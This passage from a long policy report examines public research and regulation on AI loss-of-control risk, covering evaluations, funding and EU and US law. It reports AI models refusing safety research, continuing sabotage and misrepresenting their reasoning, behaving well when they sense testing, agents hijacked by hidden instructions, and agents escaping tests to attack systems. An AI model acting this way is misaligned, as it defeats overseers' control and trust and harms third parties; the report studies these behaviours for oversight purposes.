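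The study covers only cybersecurity tasks. It also relies on the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. AISI suspects that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but it could not check this without access to Anthropic's training records.

### A theorem about debate

The Alignment Project made its first 60 grants only in February 2026, so AISI's own staff are a better source of finished alignment research. In June 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind. The paper presents a theoretical result on how people could check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do.

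The basic idea is to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One makes a claim, such as that a new drug is safe, and breaks it into smaller claims. The other challenges one of these. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge never has to understand the whole argument.

A dishonest debater can win with a very long argument. Suppose it offers 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Its honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, but finding the false step could take more computing power than anyone has. The judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted and accepts it.

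In the new method, one system, the prover, supplies the steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. Instead, the prover has to pick a step and show that its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all the steps are correct, so the judge has reason to doubt the conclusion. If the prover can't tell which step is false either, it can't show that any estimate is wrong.

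The three researchers proved that, under certain conditions, an honest system can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The main condition is that the honest argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates don't reverse its conclusion. Long chains of reasoning often don't meet this condition. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%, but raising the figure for each step to 99.99% raises the total to about 90%. Few people can judge a difference that small. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and the theorem doesn't cover them. It also doesn't show that training will produce systems that play the game well, or that a judge will get the simplest questions right.

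### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their models to do safety research, so it matters whether the models would sabotage it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, how much freedom the model had and whether it would be replaced by another model. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models frequently refused to do safety research.

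In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, refused much less often. AISI also gave models partly completed tasks in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

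A model that never starts sabotage may therefore still continue it. The July incident fits this pattern. Mythos 5 was already far into a failing task when it began acting against the maintainer, and the replays began from a summary of that work. Tests that always start without any earlier work could miss both problems.

### CAISI on Chinese models

The American centre, CAISI, has published less on alignment, but its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek included a test of whether outsiders could take over an AI agent. The testers gave agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in material the agents had to read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the study, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent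 fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details.

This is loss of control only in a weak sense, because the owner loses control to another person, not to the AI. CAISI is also meant to promote American AI, so its comparisons with Chinese rivals are more convincing when someone else checks them. AISI took part in the July 2026 test of Kimi K3, in which the model trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability.

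AISI found in 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, governments may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

### From present models to superintelligence

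People who cite these findings as evidence about superintelligence are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. Some current models take harmful actions to complete a task, even when they can state that the actions are harmful.
2. Superintelligent systems will have the same tendency, because developers will train them in similar ways and won't have found a reliable cure.
3. A superintelligent system that acted this way could defeat people's attempts to stop it.
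4. Building superintelligence could therefore lead to a permanent loss of control.

The first step has good support, at least for cybersecurity. The second is the weakest because it is a prediction about how future developers will train systems very different from today's, and the available trends are mixed. The third is plausible because a system that far exceeds the best human hackers and strategists would be hard to contain, although it would still need access to computers, money or people.

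Among Anthropic's models, the rate of attempts to deliver an attack fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to zero with Opus 5.5. If that reflects better alignment, a company can largely remove a dangerous tendency within a few months of discovering it. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero to 7% and then 32% as they became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles had held back the less capable models. Both trends are harder to interpret because the Anthropic models suspected they were being tested and Astra believed its surroundings were fake.

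In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals result. A method that controls a weak system may fail once the system is strong enough to resist, and people may not survive to try again. On this view, bad behaviour in current models is a warning, but good behaviour would offer little reassurance about stronger ones.

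Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep control of advanced AI through audits, monitoring, limits on access and the other safeguards they use with complex technology. They say many failures should come to light while the stakes are low, because businesses have reason not to give important work to unreliable systems. The July incident gives their argument some support, since nobody was harmed and Anthropic's later models did better. But AISI discovered the attack only afterwards, from odd network traffic, even though it was running the test to find dangerous behaviour. Their argument also assumes that people will still be able to recognise a failure when AI knows far more than they do.

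Some doubts about this kind of research came from inside AISI. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals. The October study avoids some of these mistakes because it changed one body of evidence at a time, counted the results and compared several models. But "motivated reasoning" is still a term from human psychology, and the evidence for what causes it in the models is indirect.

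One real attack in testing proves that a model can attack, but finding none doesn't rule out rare attacks. If a model never attacks in 300 independent runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, it would attack about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. The 1% limit holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and a superintelligent system might be much better at telling tests from real use.

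*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research subject separate from ordinary evaluations. Researchers with access to developers' training records could usefully compare successive models, using only runs that the models don't identify as possible tests. If the rate of attacks rose with ability, the second step would be considerably stronger. If it stayed near zero through several generations, the prediction would look weaker, though it would still concern systems more capable than any the researchers had tested.

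## How large is the public effort?

The governments that publish budgets for research on the risks of advanced AI together spend about $125 million a year, and Britain provides more than four-fifths of that. The total leaves out programmes with no stated duration, secret defence work and everything China spends, but it includes a good deal of work on criminals' use of AI, which has little to do with AGI.

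### Public money by country

The sterling figures use the October 2026 exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, about $1.34 to the pound. The other figures use assumed rates of $1.15 to the euro, $0.75 to the Singapore dollar, and $0.70 to both the Canadian and the Australian dollar.

| Country | Programme | Sum | US dollars | Years | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
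| Britain | AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240m | $321m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | $80m |
| Britain | AISI, October 2026 addition | £120m | $161m | not stated | unknown |
| Britain | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | $79m | mid-2024 to end of 2027 | $23m |
| Britain and partners | Alignment Project | £27m, partly private | $36m | not stated | unknown |
| United States | CAISI | $30m | $30m | fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10m |
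| United States | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m, partly private | $20m | calls in 2023 and 2024 | closed |
| United States | AI Forge | no total published | unknown | from 2026 | unknown |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | $35m | five years | $7m |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | $21m | four years | $5m |
| European Union | AI Office safety contracts | €9.08m | $10m | not stated | unknown |
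| Singapore | Nanyang centre, including other work on digital trust | S$50m | $38m | from 2022 | unknown |
| China, Japan, South Korea | no comparable official figure | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Only five rows have both a sum and a period, and their yearly averages add up to $125 million. If AISI spends its extra £120 million over three years, the Alignment Project lasts two years and the EU's contracts last three, the yearly total would rise by about $75 million, to roughly $200 million.

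Even the largest entry, £240 million for the AI Security Institute, is approximate. Civil Service World reported it as part of a £2 billion AI plan, which runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30 according to Highways Magazine. That averages £60 million a year, but the institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year.

### Why the count is uncertain

Comparisons of public funding often put multi-year totals next to annual budgets. *AI on a budget*, by Dudley-Nicholson, reports on an Australian Senate hearing about why the country's institute had so little money. It lists A$29.9 million over four years for Australia, $50 million over five years for Canada and $120 million a year for Britain. Britain's annual budget is therefore about 16 times Australia's, though comparing the listed figures without their periods would make it look only four times as large. Australia's institute gets only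 A$3.5 million in its first year.

The American centre, CAISI, has the opposite problem because Congress funds it one year at a time. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) ranked it last among the institutes compared, but said it would rise to "middling at best" if every budget were annual. The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at almost six times.

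Private money also complicates the count, because the Alignment Project has included some since its launch, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's public backers, such as ARIA and the Canadian institute, have their own budgets, so adding the whole project to those budgets would count some money twice. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government announced in March 2025, has no separate row because it could also be counted twice.

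Some support comes in kind. AISI has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, and nobody has published the value of its share. Companies also give credits for their models, which probably cost them less to provide than they charge customers.

Defence and intelligence agencies disclose little about their work on these risks. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research began with £8.22 million of government money, and its partners include GCHQ and the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to Sims. The laboratory's public description doesn't give the share of its work that concerns AI escaping control rather than ordinary hacking.

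Labels such as "Super Intelligence" don't help measure the effort either, and budget lines move between departments. According to Computer Weekly, a British minister announced in July 2026 that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, would go to a new business and science department. Anyone following AISI's spending through its old department's accounts will lose track of it.

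### One package, four totals

Britain's autumn 2026 AI package includes anywhere from £120 million to more than £700 million for research on AI risk, depending on how broadly one defines that research.

| What counts | Total |
|---|---|
| AISI | £120m |
| AISI and the new unit for rogue AI agents | £160m |
| the four items that techUK groups under "AI security" | £415m |
| the whole package | more than £700m |

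The increase to £415 million comes from biosecurity and cyber defence. Some of that money will go toward protecting people from dangerous uses of AI, but much of it pays for using AI to find disease outbreaks and software flaws. techUK's list of four items leaves out the unit for rogue agents, even though that unit is more relevant to loss of control than most of the items listed.

CNA's figure of $800 million for "AI security" is broader still. It includes a chip design academy, a healthcare prize and investment in robotics companies. AISI accounts for about a fifth of the total.

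The American figures can be inflated in the same way. For fiscal 2026, Congress agreed to give NIST $55 million for AI research, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. Counting the full $55 million as safety research would overstate CAISI's budget at least fivefold.

### Philanthropy, companies and general AI spending

Private donors may now spend as much as governments do, but the estimates are patchy. *Brief Analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a LessWrong post based on Open Philanthropy's grants database, counted $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024 up to October, about two-thirds of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later awarded $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit that former AISI researchers founded. If the grant lasts four years,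 it provides $40 million a year, half of AISI's regular budget.

AI companies disclose much less about their safety spending. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that much. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology disclosed one of the few precise figures, OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, but this is a donation to outsiders and does not show the company's internal budget.

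Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA. The $125 million in the five public programmes is at most about 1% of that, and the more generous public total of $200 million is at most about 1.7%. Anthropic's expenses include its own safety research as well as computing, salaries and sales, so this does not compare safety work with other work. It does show how little money governments have if they want to check the developers' claims independently.

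Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI at $109 billion in the United States alone in 2024, nearly 900 times the yearly public total.

Governments also spend far more on developing and using AI than on its risks. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is £400 million a year, more than six times AISI's regular budget. Some of the £1.6 billion may go to safety, since "responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of UKRI's six priorities.

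The U.S. government has pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026). That is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, though the pledge may cover several years. The Trump administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*), but Congress hasn't approved the request.

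### Safety's share of AI papers

Another way to measure the effort is to count papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to classify papers in a large database. It estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research published from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 30,000 articles, concerned safety.

The estimate is useful mainly as a rough guide. It ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, leaves out unpublished company research, and counts minor and major papers equally. A broad definition of safety can also include a paper on making image recognition work in fog, so the share for loss of control would be smaller than 2%.

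### Is it too small?

Several politicians and researchers want more public funding. Representative Jay Obernolte wants about $100 million a year for CAISI. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* proposes up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute, about 13 times its present average, and calls this a "rounding error" in an A$735 billion budget. The sum is small relative to the budget, but that shows only that Australia could afford it, which is true of almost any research programme.

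In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard, under which companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and related problems. Britain spends about £77 million a year on AISI and Safeguarded AI, which is 16% of the £477 million total when UKRI's £400 million is included. Britain would have to roughly double that share to reach a third, unless enough of UKRI's work also counted as safety research. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, however. If AI budgets doubled because computers became more expensive, the rule would double safety spending whether or not there was more useful research to fund.

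A better test is to compare the cost of the work with the harm it could prevent. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises Luca Righetti's estimate of that harm for one danger, a virus attack planned with AI's help. He calculated that if AI helped an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. He put the expected harm at 12,000 more deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

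If that scenario were certain, $125 million a year of research would pay for itself by reducing the harm by 0.125%. If the scenario had only a 1 in 10 chance, the research would have to reduce the harm by 1.25% to break even, which still seems a modest requirement. Righetti's reviewers gave similar median estimates but were very uncertain. The calculation also concerns misuse, and nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the harm from loss of control.

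This is a good argument for governments to spend at least as much as they do now. Spending is adequate when another million would prevent less than a million's worth of harm, so governments need to know how much harm it would prevent before deciding whether to spend more. The first grants in a neglected field usually achieve more than later ones.

AISI's rejected applications give some idea of what more money could buy. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million at its average grant. In the earlier Systemic Safety Grants, 62 proposals passed the first review but were not funded, and they would have cost up to £12 million. AISI could therefore have spent up to about £30 million more on projects that had already passed one round of selection. Some of these probably deserved to be rejected, but others were probably worth funding.

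### People, access and authority

The main reply to calls for more funding is that qualified people and access to models are scarcer than money. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, describes expertise and staffing in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce". GovAI's three-month fellowship, one of the routes into the field, had a record 74 participants in 2025.

If Congress gave CAISI Obernolte's $100 million, that would be enough for 400 employees at $250,000 each, but CAISI could hardly hire that many good researchers in a year. AISI, which pays more, took from 2023 until early 2026 to grow to just over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). CAISI could instead spend much of the money on computing, outside contractors or university grants. It could also offer higher salaries, which would make recruitment easier, so the shortage of people is partly due to a lack of money.

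A bigger budget helps a government body less when it lacks authority. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI. Yet it had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, even though it appears to have tested at least one of them days earlier. In June 2026 the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments.

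Evaluators depend on AI companies for access to their models. Both OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, but neither lists any from CAISI. AISI has more staff, so money may explain part of the difference, but no federal body or AI company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position, because the companies can limit their access or stop using them.

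These limits matter most for testing frontier models. A mathematician working on alignment theory may need only a salary and some computing time, and the Alignment Project had more than 800 applicants for that kind of support. Governments could probably spend more on such work immediately and to good effect. Giving CAISI a legal right to test models before release and publish the results would cost little, and without that right, much of a larger budget could be wasted.

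## How does long-term research fit with the regulation of AI in use?

Research can become regulation in four stages. Someone suspects a danger, researchers develop a test that measures it, experts write a standard based on the test, and a law requires companies to meet the standard. The risk of losing control of AI has moved furthest through these stages in the European Union, where developers of the most advanced models have been legally required to assess it since August 2025. In the United States, developers face state laws with much smaller fines and voluntary federal commitments.

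### From suspicion to legal duty

In the mid-2010s, loss of control was mostly a subject for theorists. By 2025, testers at AISI could measure parts of the problem, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

The EU passed the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, before it had a standard. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks. The phrase comes almost word for word from the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, which had no legal force.

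Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not explain how to test for loss of control, but a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and AI that improves other AI without human involvement.

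Developers who follow the code must always assess the risk of loss of control, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They can't skip the assessment even if they think loss of control is implausible.

Research also helped identify useful rules. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. The experts particularly favored sharing reports of safety incidents, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. All three measures are in the code. Because the survey measured expert opinion, it doesn't show how much harm the measures prevent.

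### What the code requires

Suppose a company is training a model that may be able to do much of its AI research. Under the code, it has to:

1. **Set risk tiers.** These must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The first tier might be a model that can copy itself when someone gives it a password, and the second a model that can steal the password. The company also has to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
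2. **Test the model.** The tests have to guard against a model that hides its abilities, and testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
3. **Hire outside evaluators.** They must be independent and have enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 working days in most cases.
4. **Decide whether to continue.** The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests.
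5. **Report to the AI Office.** The report is due before release and has to describe how the company plans to develop the model over the following six months.
6. **Report serious incidents.** The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The code applies to future systems as well as present ones. Because of the forecasts in the first step, a company must plan for models it has not built. The security rules also count AI models among possible "insider threats", a term that companies normally use for dishonest employees.

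The code can also keep up with research, because it often requires companies to use "state of the art" methods, which it defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. If a university team found a much better way to detect sandbagging, companies might have to adopt it without any change in the law.

As an exception to the rule on outside evaluators, a company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. Christoph (2026) describes qualified independent evaluators as very scarce in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Governments that train more evaluators therefore make the exception harder for companies to use.

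Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has to show another way that it meets its legal duties, and can expect more requests for information than the signatories.

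Some research is about rules that already exist. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examined what it means for a company to make specific people responsible for systemic risk, and drew on other safety-critical industries to produce a checklist. A duty is hard to enforce if nobody in the company knows who is responsible for it.

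### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, including by examining source code, and finally require the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

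The EU delayed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products, such as toys, start on 2 August 2028. These rules deal with present harms, so the EU is enforcing its duties on frontier models before many of its protections for people assessed by ordinary AI systems.

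The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

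On 6 November, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the EU had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office also asked about reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

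By early December, the Commission had sent only requests for information. It planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

Researchers are helping to enforce the Act. It gives the office a panel of independent scientists, who can formally warn it about a systemic risk and so prompt an evaluation. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and self-improving AI. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who welcomed Britain's attention to long-term risk in 2021.

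The office is short of staff. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

### Does the Act apply to testing?

The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the Act does not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it happened during a test. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules, which do not apply during testing, start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

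The answer matters for superintelligence because the most capable systems exist inside companies before anyone else can use them. If the lawyers are right, a company could lose control of a system months before release without breaking the Act. If the official is right, the company would be liable, but perhaps only after it lost control. The threat of a fine might make the company more careful, but a fine would do little good if nobody could recover control.

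Signatories to the code agree to assess risks throughout development. But the code is only a way of complying with the Act, so it can't extend the Act's legal scope. The Commission could settle the question by clarifying the exemption or by winning a case in court.

### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, also drew on research. Legislators adopted key elements of a report by a state working group of experts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

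California's law explicitly covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, and is clearer than the EU's law on that point. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

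The penalties are small. ZwillGen, another law firm, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for Alphabet would be about 10,000 times as large.

California is using much older laws to punish OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

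Laws like these can cover a company's testing even if nobody has written a standard for loss of control. But they usually apply after harm has occurred, and a court still has to decide which safeguards would have been adequate. Published research on containing and monitoring agents could help the court decide.

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* also provides for research by creating a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for safe and ethical AI that would give academics access to more computing power. The design is due by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. All of this depends on state funding.

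New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October 2026, California passed laws to check the qualifications of AI auditors. These checks will matter more as other governments require audits.

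### Federal promises and a federal bill

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government can examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring attribute the order mainly to concern about the models' cyber abilities. The system can cover each new generation of models, but only if the developers agree.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised four layers of protection:

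- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditor.

The controls cover training, when a model that is not yet on sale may already be dangerous. But nobody can fine a company under the Accord for missing the 31 December and 31 January milestones. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

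The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would make many of these promises compulsory. Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers licensed by the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The separate proposal to ban superintelligence would go further.

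The bill is part of a package that would also limit state law. Saxena reports that the package, as first drafted, would override state rules on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years, which Congress could extend. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. Trahan's office expected federal law to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

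The federal package could be an improvement on state law, because it would let the federal government stop development, a power that SB 53 lacks. But Obernolte and Trahan split the package into separate bills. If Congress overrode state laws without passing the duties in the FRONTIER Act, developers in the United States would have fewer binding rules on loss of control than they have now.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Binding? | Does it reach future systems? |
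|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on models with systemic risk | in force, no fines yet | yes | yes, but its application to testing is disputed |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | delayed to 2027 and 2028 | yes, once they apply | no, mainly present harms |
| California's SB 53 | in force | yes | yes, including internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | starts on 1 January 2027 | yes | yes, as large developers release new models |
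| Illinois's audit law | enacted | yes | yes, through audits of frontier developers |
| June 2026 executive order | in force | no | yes, if developers cooperate |
| White House Accord | first deadline on 31 December | no | yes, during training and use |
| FRONTIER Act | before Congress | would be | yes, including power to suspend development |

### Should the researchers have legal powers?

AISI and CAISI test models but can't compel a developer to provide one. The EU's AI Office can, but before August 2026 the EU also depended on developers to give access voluntarily. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Virkkunen said access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers, according to Agence Europe.

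Keeping research separate from enforcement has several advantages. Companies may be more open with scientists who can't fine them. The scientists can study dangers that no law mentions yet, and they don't have to spend time preparing cases that will hold up in court. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter complained that AI Office staff always had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a separate foresight unit. They also praised AISI's pay and fast recruitment, although an institute with legal powers could offer both.

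Separating research from regulation is a problem when a company would rather not cooperate. AISI could not test its explanation of the Mythos 5 incident, for example, without Anthropic's training records. A finding can also be ignored if the researchers have no power to act on it and the regulator has no duty to respond.

American aviation has a useful compromise, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. The board can't fine an airline, but it can subpoena evidence. An AI institute could likewise have a legal right to access models and records but no power to punish. If the regulator rejected any of the institute's recommendations, it would have to explain why publicly.

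Some companies might be less candid with an institute that had a right to their records. The right would probably still do more good than harm, because voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide. But legal powers are not enough by themselves, as the Commission found when it learned about incidents from newspapers.

### Research in place of rules

Critics suspect governments of funding research to put off regulation. A grant costs little, annoys no company and lets a minister claim to be acting. Britain's government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but AISI still can't compel a developer to do anything. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm before acting.

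Defenders of the research reply that nobody can enforce a rule unless they can tell whether a company has broken it. Suppose a law allowed a model to try to escape in at most one in a million tasks. To be 95% confident that a model complied, testers would need about three million independent runs without an attempt. At $10 a run, that would cost $30 million, and the result would be weak evidence if the model could detect that it was being tested.

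Rules written too early can also become outdated. The chairs of the code's safety chapter assumed that the EU's duties on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. A small AI Office could then spend much of its time on models that pose little risk of escaping human control.

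But the reply applies only to rules that set a limit on danger. A regulator can already check whether a company hired an outside evaluator or reported a breach within five days, and neither check requires a reliable test for loss of control. These duties also produce evidence for researchers. From 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report, which could show whether escapes are becoming more common.

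A company can follow procedural rules and still report misleading results. In November 2026, an open letter to EU leaders, signed by Stuart Russell and others, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Doing so takes technical research, so governments that want stronger rules have a reason to fund more of it.

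Governments are justified in waiting for better tests before they set numerical limits on the risk of losing control of AI. They have much less reason to delay mandatory incident reporting and outside evaluations, which the EU already requires but the US federal government still leaves to voluntary commitments by companies.

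## Does attention to superintelligence come at the expense of present harms?

Governments have limited money, staff and legislative time. Critics argue that whatever governments devote to superintelligence leaves less for people whom AI is already hurting. There is little evidence so far that this has happened. Work on bias has lost official support in Britain and the United States, but mainly for political reasons other than concern about superintelligence.

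### The objection

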